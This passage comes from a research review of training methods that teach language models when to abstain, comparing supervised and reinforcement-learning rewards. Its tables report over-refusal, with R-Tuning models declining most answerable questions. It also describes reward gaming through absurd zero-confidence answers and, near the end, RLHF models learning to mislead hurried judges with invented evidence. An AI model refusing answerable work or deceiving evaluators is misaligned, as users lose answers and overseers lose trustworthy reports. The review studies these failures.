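If a developer samples 256 answers to each question and labels the question as known when at least one is correct, many questions that the model almost always gets wrong will count as known. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this rule when they tested R-Tuning in *TIAR*. Labeling questions by the share of correct answers, as in Multisample, avoids this problem.

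### Topics, difficulty and refusal phrases

A model trained on labels marking whether its answers are correct might learn only that certain topics are hard. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language just by recognizing which language it is. To test for this shortcut, they kept each question and its label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong option. If the model relied on topics alone, it should have learned just as much from these data. A model trained on them learned a surprising amount but did significantly worse than one trained on the real answers, so topics account for only part of the skill.

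They also found that Mistral 7B, after training on graded answers, predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did. Predicting a model's errors well therefore does not require access to its internal state, and may not be evidence of self-knowledge. Data from Zhang, Diao and colleagues support this. GPT-3.5's answers to their questions usually varied more on those that a Llama model had failed, so the same questions were mostly hard for both models.

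A warning based on general difficulty can still help users. It will fail where a model's knowledge is unusual, for example if the model has learned an obscure subject well and a popular one badly.

Lin, Hilton and Evans checked whether simple cues could explain GPT-3's stated confidence. They trained a small statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 scored better than this model on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177, but its advantage was negligible on questions with several right answers (0.290 against 0.297). GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ from those in the earlier table.

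The model might also learn when to use a refusal phrase from the style of a question. The choice of phrase seems less of a concern. When Lin, Hilton and Evans replaced words like "low" and "highest" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", GPT-3's calibration improved very slightly, so it did not depend on the usual meanings of confidence words. But GPT-3 also seemed to output only the exact percentages it had seen in training, which suggests it had learned the scale fairly superficially.

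Ferrando and colleagues' results are evidence that refusals can depend on more than style, since the features they found respond to names and were identified without using refusals. The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Yang and colleagues' tests show that training on trivia can carry over to questions about scientific papers. These results don't guarantee that a model will learn the right cue in a particular training run.

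### Refusing too much

Tests on more recent models show that the method can generalize badly. Gao, Huang and colleagues applied a version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with "I don't know" to Llama 3.1 8B, using training questions from Natural Questions. They tested the resulting model on that dataset and on trivia, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The last column below is calculated from the others.

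| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Prompting | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Natural Questions | R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | Prompting | 71.6% | 27.1% | 1.3% | 73% |
| TriviaQA | R-Tuning | 55.4% | 8.7% | 35.9% | 86% |
| BioASQ | Prompting | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 56% |
| BioASQ | R-Tuning | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 81% |
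| ARC-Challenge | Prompting | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% | 82% |
| ARC-Challenge | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% | 84% |

On the first three tests, R-Tuning made the remaining answers much more trustworthy, but it also removed many correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0, R-Tuning improves the total on all three tests.

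On ARC-Challenge, the model declined seven-eighths of the questions, although it could answer most of them, and its accuracy on the rest hardly rose. Its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer the question. The change to multiple-choice questions may have triggered them, which would mean the model had learned the wrong cue for declining. Llama also failed most Natural Questions, so the training data contained many refusals and may have taught it to decline by default.

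The outcome of R-Tuning varies with the base model. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 87.4% of the questions after R-Tuning, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 9.3%. In Pan and colleagues' tests, R-Tuning was among the strongest methods on two datasets for Qwen3 8B but the weakest on Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect the method depends on how well the base model follows instructions. They trained each model only once, on 656 questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

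Supervised training can avoid excessive refusal. Yang and colleagues' models declined 10–16% of the trivia questions they had been able to answer, though this rose to 24% for Multisample on another dataset. Developers can also keep the answer and attach a confidence to it, as in the original R-Tuning. A user who can tolerate more errors can then choose a lower confidence threshold without retraining the model. Gao, Huang and colleagues found that RL with fixed rewards also drove models towards constant refusal.

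### Where the labels come from

These methods minimize the same loss as behavior cloning, but the training data contains "I don't know" where this particular model failed a test, rather than where a person lacked the answer. In Yang and colleagues' data, even the correct answers came from the model. R-Tuning and similar methods therefore combine the SFT loss with information about the model's own outputs, which Jiang and colleagues associate with RL.

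Kapoor and colleagues argue that a perfect imitator of human writing would reproduce human calibration, which is poor on unfamiliar tasks. They also argue that RLHF that penalized poor calibration would be akin to fine-tuning on graded answers. No amount of human text records which questions a new model will get wrong, so someone has to ask the model questions and check its answers.

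## Rewards that teach a model when to answer and when to abstain

Supervised methods grade a model's answers, then use the grades to write the training text. In reinforcement learning, grading continues throughout training, and the model learns from the points its answers receive. The points given for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" then largely determine how often the model abstains.

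### How the penalty for errors sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This exceeds 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answering pays above | Guessing a birthday earns | A 60% answer earns | An 80% answer earns |
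|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

With no penalty for wrong answers ($\lambda = 0$), a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so there is no incentive to abstain. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right can set $\lambda$ to 9.

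Only the differences between the three rewards matter. For rewards $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{abstain}}$ and $r_{\text{wrong}}$, the threshold is

$$\frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

This gives a threshold of 60% for the version of Kang and colleagues' experiment that taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, and 0% for the version that taught it to guess.

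The rule describes the best behavior for a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. Training does not supply $p$, so the model has to connect the scores to some signal of its own, such as how familiar a name is. Without such a signal, the best it could do is treat all questions alike. If it got 40% of its answers right, it would abstain on everything at $\lambda = 1$ and answer everything at $\lambda = 0$.

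### Rewarding an honest confidence

A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. The alternative is to have the model state a confidence with each answer and to reward it for stating the confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

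$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses points for confident errors and for right answers given with low confidence. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The right-hand side is largest when $q = p$, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. A model that states $q = p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

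The second property does not hold for every proper scoring rule. If the reward were correctness minus log loss, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model could then gain by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded rule such as the Brier score avoids this if correctness has enough weight. They warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, encourage the same behavior. Doubling the weight of the Brier term would also restore the problem, because an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right would earn −0.125 on average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) likewise concludes that correctness must weigh more than calibration.

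Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5 7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. One comparison model was rewarded only for correct answers. They also paired this model with a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5 trained with supervised learning to predict which answers were right.

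The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
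| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss in answer accuracy. Most of the gain comes from the reward rather than the uncertainty analysis that RLCR models write before stating their confidence. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

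The supervised classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running two large models. On the other datasets, RLCR's calibration error is still large, at 0.21. The model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question across attempts, with confidences that totaled more than 100%. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, about the same as Kapoor and colleagues achieved with supervised training on other questions. So RLCR's confidence scores are accurate on average but only moderately good at identifying errors.

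### TruthRL's three-way reward

A model trained with RLCR always answers, so it still states falsehoods unless someone filters out its low-confidence answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead includes abstention in the reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the rule above with $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 50%.

They train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

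1. The model receives a question, with a prompt that permits "I don't know", and generates a group of $G$ responses.
2. Another language model compares each response with a reference answer and assigns its reward.
3. The training program computes the advantage of each response, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group.
4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. A small penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

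The advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here are the advantages for four possible groups of four responses. The last column shows the advantage of abstaining under a two-way reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else.

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Abstention, two-way reward |
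|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 abstention | +0.58 | −1.73 | – | −1.73 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 4 abstentions | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Abstaining never has a positive advantage under the two-way reward, so training can only discourage it. The three-way reward makes abstaining more probable whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a right answer discourages abstention, but the second row shows an exception.

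The researchers trained chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In one setting the model had only its own knowledge, and in the other it also received retrieved documents, which could be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives averages for Llama over the four sets. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The abstention rates are calculated from the other figures.

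| Method | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | No | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
| R-Tuning | No | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
| RL, two-way reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |
| Prompting | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
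| SFT on correct answers | Yes | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| RL, two-way reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

SFT on correct answers did the most harm when the model had no documents, as expected from Schulman's argument, because many of the answers were beyond the model's knowledge. With the two-way reward, the model gave the most correct answers but never abstained. Without documents, TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL gave 50% more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, so it was better at choosing when to abstain.

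A program that always outputs "I don't know" would score 0. Every method except TruthRL fell below 0 without documents. TruthRL also fell below 0 on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, in all four combinations of model and setting. For Qwen without documents, R-Tuning scored slightly higher than TruthRL on MuSiQue and Natural Questions, though both scores were just below 0. TruthRL had the higher average, 5.7 to −1.5.

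The comparison may also understate how well R-Tuning can perform. Wei and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training answer only for questions that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. This rule counts too many questions as known, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues. However, Wei and colleagues also tested a second supervised method, which trains the model on its own reasoning, ending in either a right answer or "I don't know". For Llama without documents, this method scored −25.1, even lower than R-Tuning.

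The most striking difference was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that neither method used in training. After R-Tuning, Llama declined to answer 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% it solved with prompting alone. Larger models gained less from TruthRL. On CRAG with documents, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 1.9 to 27.4, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 29.1 to 40.0.

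Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds below follow from the general formula, and the results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

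As the theory predicts, the model abstained more when the threshold was higher. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their score also gives 0 points for abstaining. If it gave half a point, the model in the last row would have the highest score, 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with a reward of 0. The best reward therefore depends on how much a user minds errors compared with missing answers.

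### Estimating the knowledge boundary from a group of answers

TruthRL gives every abstention the same reward, whether the model could have answered the question or not. The group of responses contains more information, because the other responses show how often the model gets this question right. Four methods from 2026 use it to adjust the credit for abstaining:

- KARL, by Gao and colleagues, treats a question as within the model's knowledge if any response in the group is right. Abstaining then costs 1 point, as much as a wrong answer. If no response is right, abstaining earns 1 point.
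- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, apply the same test to 16 responses. They also train the model to write a judgment of its own reasoning before it gives a final answer.
- TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, uses the share $\hat p$ of right answers among the responses that attempt one. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use the same counts but allow for small samples. They start from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, update it with the group's right and wrong answers, and compute the probability $q$ that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%. Abstaining earns $0.5(2q-1)$.

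The table below shows the credit each method would assign to an abstention in a group of eight responses, two of which are abstentions. The TIAR figures are added to the advantage, while the others are rewards. The REIN figures include only the part of the reward that concerns abstaining.

| Right and wrong answers | TruthRL | KARL and REIN | TIAR | CalibraRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 6 wrong | 0 | +1 | +1.00 | +0.49 |
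| 1 right, 5 wrong | 0 | −1 | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

KARL and REIN encourage abstention when no attempt in a group is right and discourage it when at least one is, even if that one was a lucky guess. If the model is right 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one right answer, and a group of 16 has an 81% chance. Under KARL's rewards, before GRPO normalizes them, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > (1-p)^{7}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right and the other seven responses are assumed to attempt an answer. This holds when $p$ is above about 20%, so KARL trains a model to answer at a lower chance of being right than TruthRL does.

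Pan and colleagues found that putting the correction, $1 - 2\hat p$, directly into the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the three-way reward. The correction raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers. TIAR therefore adds the correction after computing the advantages, so those of right and wrong answers don't change.

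### How the four methods compare with R-Tuning

Each paper uses its own measure of success, so the next table converts three of them to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The figures for CalibraRL are averages over three datasets, with documents supplied.

| Method and test | R-Tuning | Fixed three-way reward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 6.4 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
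| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 6.0 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| REIN, Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65.8 | 55.3 | 73.0 |
| REIN, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| CalibraRL, Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 |
| CalibraRL, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 15.4 | 20.9 |

The new methods beat R-Tuning in five of the six rows. The exception is KARL with Qwen, which gave 26.3% right answers and 24.2% wrong ones, compared with 9.3% and 3.3% for R-Tuning. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first here too, because their reliability score heavily penalizes a model for abstaining on most of the questions it could answer correctly. The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each one lost 3 points, the fixed three-way reward would beat KARL on Llama, 0.4 to −7.4.

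REIN's lead over R-Tuning was smaller on some other tests, such as ARC-Challenge, where Qwen answered 86.5% of attempted questions correctly with REIN and 86.1% with R-Tuning. The gains are hard to credit to the boundary estimate alone, because REIN also has the model judge its own reasoning. After R-Tuning, Llama attempted 90% of the GSM8K problems in Huang and colleagues' tests but fewer than 10% in Wei and colleagues' TruthRL study, so a poor result for R-Tuning in one study is weak evidence about supervised training in general.

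With Llama, CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL (14% of all questions against 20%) but also gave fewer right answers (36% against 42%). With Qwen, it made fewer errors and gave more right answers. The boundary estimate contributed little, since replacing it with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining lowered the average score for Llama only from 21.8 to 21.6.

The evidence for TIAR is the weakest. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes many unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises. They measured how many of these questions the model declined and how many of its refusals were justified. On the combined score, TIAR beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce. Training also seems unstable. The results collapsed when the researchers multiplied the correction by 0.3, but not when they multiplied it by 0, 0.5 or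 1.

### Two ways to stop learning

Goldberg points out that RL cannot reinforce abstention if the model never abstains. A similar problem arises if the model rarely abstains. If it abstains 0.1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains an abstention less than 1% of the time, so the reward for abstaining almost never takes effect. If it abstains 6% of the time, as Llama 3.1 8B did on Natural Questions when prompted, 39% of groups contain an abstention.

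Gao and colleagues tested KARL by training a model in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only correctness, and the model stopped abstaining altogether. In the second, they switched to KARL's full reward, but the model produced no abstentions to reward, so it never resumed abstaining and answered 44.5% of the questions wrongly.

The opposite failure is a model that always abstains. Every response then earns the same reward, all advantages are zero, and learning from the reward stops. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the fixed three-way reward often pushed models toward constant abstention. Many early groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always has a positive advantage. With batches of 64, Llama soon declined every question. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* presents a theory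 of such collapses and treats them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize errors.

A reward can therefore have the right optimum and still fail if training gets stuck before reaching it. Wei and colleagues also used batches of 64 and reported no collapse with their main set-up, so settings other than batch size probably matter too.

To counter the early pressure to abstain, KARL uses the correctness-only reward for half of the data in the first stage and its own reward for the rest. The correctness-only reward removes this pressure because it gives every response 0 in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The other half of the data ensures that the model still abstains sometimes when the second stage begins. On Natural Questions, this mixture gave 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong answers, compared with 36.0% and 14.0% when KARL's reward was used alone from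 the start.

### Whether to start with supervised examples

Schulman and Goldberg suggested first using supervised examples to teach the model to say "I don't know", then using RL to teach it when to say so. The evidence on whether this warm start helps is mixed.

*Mem-π* (2026) supports the idea on a different task, where a model decides when to generate memories for an agent and when to output a special abstain token. When the token started at a probability near 50%, its use settled at a stable rate within about 100 training steps, but when it started near zero, its use rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the stable rate. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also begins with supervised training, on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to keep the model from favoring either answering or abstaining.

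The CalibraRL paper finds that a warm start hurts. The researchers compared applying RL straight to a chat model with applying it after R-Tuning. The figures are averages over the same three datasets as before, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's other measures.

| Model | Training | Right, among questions attempted | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning only | 62.9% | 30.5% | 16.1% |
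| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning, then CalibraRL | 60.1% | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL only | 68.7% | 36.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning only | 59.3% | 36.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning, then CalibraRL | 61.5% | 42.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL only | 65.2% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

After R-Tuning, CalibraRL made both models answer more often, which produced more right answers but also more wrong ones. For Llama, the errors increased so much that its answers became less trustworthy than after R-Tuning alone.

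But these chat models did not need a warm start to learn how to word an abstention. With prompting alone, Llama already declined about 36% of the questions and Qwen about 25%. The test therefore provides little evidence about a base model that hardly ever abstains, which is the case Schulman had in mind.

A warm start can also damage other abilities. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained their model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. Compared with RLCR alone, this lowered calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew. For a chat model, permitting "I don't know" in the prompt may be the safer way to get the first abstentions.

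### Answers that are partly right

All of these rewards treat an answer as either right or wrong, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge suits short answers better than long or open-ended ones. By LeCun's formula, a biography of 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, has a 36% chance of containing no errors. With $\lambda = 1$ and a scorer that rejects any text containing an error, the model should decline to write the biography, even though 19 of the 20 claims would be right on average.

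Scoring each claim separately would avoid this. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses $\lambda$ points, the model should include only the claims in which its confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. According to Huang and colleagues, a method called KnowRL already gives factual feedback on individual claims, though on those in the model's reasoning.

Claim-level scoring has its own problems. If the score is the sum over all claims, the model can raise it by adding trivial truths. If the score is the share of claims that are true, a single safe sentence scores higher than a full biography with one error in 20 claims. A developer would also have to reward relevance or completeness, which are harder to check. GRPO, as Wei and colleagues use it, gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a biography scores better than others in its group, training therefore makes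 its false claims more probable along with the true ones, unless the training program assigns credit to each claim separately.

### The scorer has to know the answer

A scorer that rejects right answers changes the threshold. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. Answering then pays only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1-f} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, the threshold is 100%, so the model can never gain by answering. Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when they graded answers with a simple rule-based check instead of a language model. The resulting model answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrongly and scored −3.6, so it gave almost no right answers and declined about 96%.

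A lenient scorer has the opposite effect. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, the threshold for answering at $\lambda = 1$ falls from 50% to 37.5%. Learned reward models can make such mistakes systematically. Kang and colleagues found that they give a default verdict on unfamiliar answers. RLCR also depends on the scorer, because the model maximizes its reward by stating the probability that the scorer will accept the answer, rather than the probability that the answer is true.

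All the methods in this section reward a model by comparing its answers with reference answers. When a question has no reference answer, the model has to extend what it learned from questions that had one. TruthRL's result on GSM8K suggests that this can work. But Gao and colleagues found that the same three-way reward made Llama decline 28% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and reduced its share of right answers from 64.3% to 53.4%.

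## How reinforcement learning can make a model less reliable

The rewards in the previous section encouraged models to abstain, but most developers have used other rewards. RLHF rewards answers that human judges seem likely to prefer. In training on mathematics and code, a program typically gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Critics of the case for RL argue that training with these rewards can make a model less reliable, and their first piece of evidence comes from OpenAI.

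### The dispute over InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked outputs from the models. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for RL. They used the name InstructGPT for a version that also trained on some pretraining text during RL.

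The contractors marked whether each output made up information. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing the models, reports that with all model sizes combined, GPT-3 hallucinated in 41.4% of cases, the SFT model in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2%. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT.) The commenter on Goldberg's essay was therefore right that RLHF more than doubled the rate compared with SFT alone.

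The reply is correct that the figure pools all three model sizes, as the paper's caption confirms. But its conclusion that SFT was better only at the largest size, and only by a small margin, is hard to reconcile with the pooled rates, which differ by 9.4 points. If SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes and each size counted equally, its advantage at the largest size would have to be at least 28 points. The margin could be small only if the mix of sizes differed between the SFT and InstructGPT outputs.

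A more serious problem for the critics is that the contractors counted made-up information in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the output should contain only information from the input. Goldberg explicitly exempts such tasks from his argument and considers supervised training very effective for them. A fair test of his claim would use questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge.

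TruthfulQA comes closer, although it targets common misconceptions more than obscure facts. Ouyang and colleagues ran it with a plain question-and-answer prompt and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table gives results for the largest models, calculated from the paper's figures. "Uninformative" answers are true but do not answer the question.

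| Model | Instruction to abstain | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | No | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| RLHF | No | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| InstructGPT | No | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT | Yes | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | Yes | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructGPT | Yes | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

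With the plain prompt, both models trained with RLHF gave far fewer false answers than the SFT model. With the instruction to abstain, InstructGPT gave more than twice as many false answers as the SFT model, and it also did worse at the two smaller sizes. Yet the model trained with RLHF but without the extra pretraining text gave the fewest false answers at every size. Whether RLHF appears to increase false answers therefore depends on the prompt and on whether training includes the extra pretraining text.

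InstructGPT is weak evidence for either side, partly because its SFT and RL models differed in more than the use of RL. The SFT model was trained for 16 passes through its data, although it began to overfit after one. The RL models started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Gekhman and colleagues later found that repeated passes over unfamiliar facts lower accuracy, so longer training may explain some of the SFT model's false answers.

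### How RL can damage calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains clearer evidence of harm. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct, with a calibration error of 0.007. After further training that included RLHF, the error was 0.074. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's two charts of these results as evidence that calibration comes from the pretraining loss, and that models can lose it when developers train them on a different objective.

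The objective that Ouyang and colleagues used shows how this can happen. Apart from the extra pretraining text, it rewards a high score and charges the model for moving away from the SFT model it started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The best policy for this objective is

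$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it, each with two possible answers. Its favored answer is right 60% of the time, and it starts out giving that answer with probability 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives its favored answer with probability $\pi$, its expected score is $0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi)$, which is highest at $\pi = 1$. This is the linear scoring rule, which rewards claims of certainty. If training also penalizes moving away from the starting probabilities, with weight $\beta = 0.1$, the model stops at 92%.

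The move to 92% raises the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 52% to 58%. But someone who samples the model 50 times would now see 92% agreement on an answer that is right only 60% of the time, so they can no longer use the level of agreement to judge which answers to doubt.

Later studies suggest that this outcome is common but avoidable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models trained beyond SFT were overconfident. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RL that rewarded only correctness made stated confidence less accurate on datasets outside the training task. Adding a score for honest confidence to the reward made it more accurate on those datasets, so the choice of reward seems to matter more than the use of RL.

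### Rewards for convincing a judge

A reward model learns from comparisons. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is lowest when the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other. So an answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that it affects the judge's choice.

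Suppose judges compare a confident invented birthday with "I don't know". In 30% of comparisons, they look up the date and reject it. In the other 70%, they don't check, and they prefer the date because it looks more helpful. The reward model then scores the invented date $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the invented date against "I don't know" by almost 5,000.

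In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people only minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some models had learned to back up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The size of the effect may not carry over to experts with more time to check.

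The instructions given to human judges can make a model less truthful or too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when judging outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one the contractors later used to count hallucinations. The instructions also asked contractors to reward humility about the limits of one's knowledge, which the researchers suspect is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked it what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

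InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited theories held by "some experts" and then added that no hard scientific evidence supports them. A hurried judge might find this answer careful, although InstructGPT invented both the theories and the experts. The researchers attribute the error to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data, so the example does not show that judges rewarded the invention.

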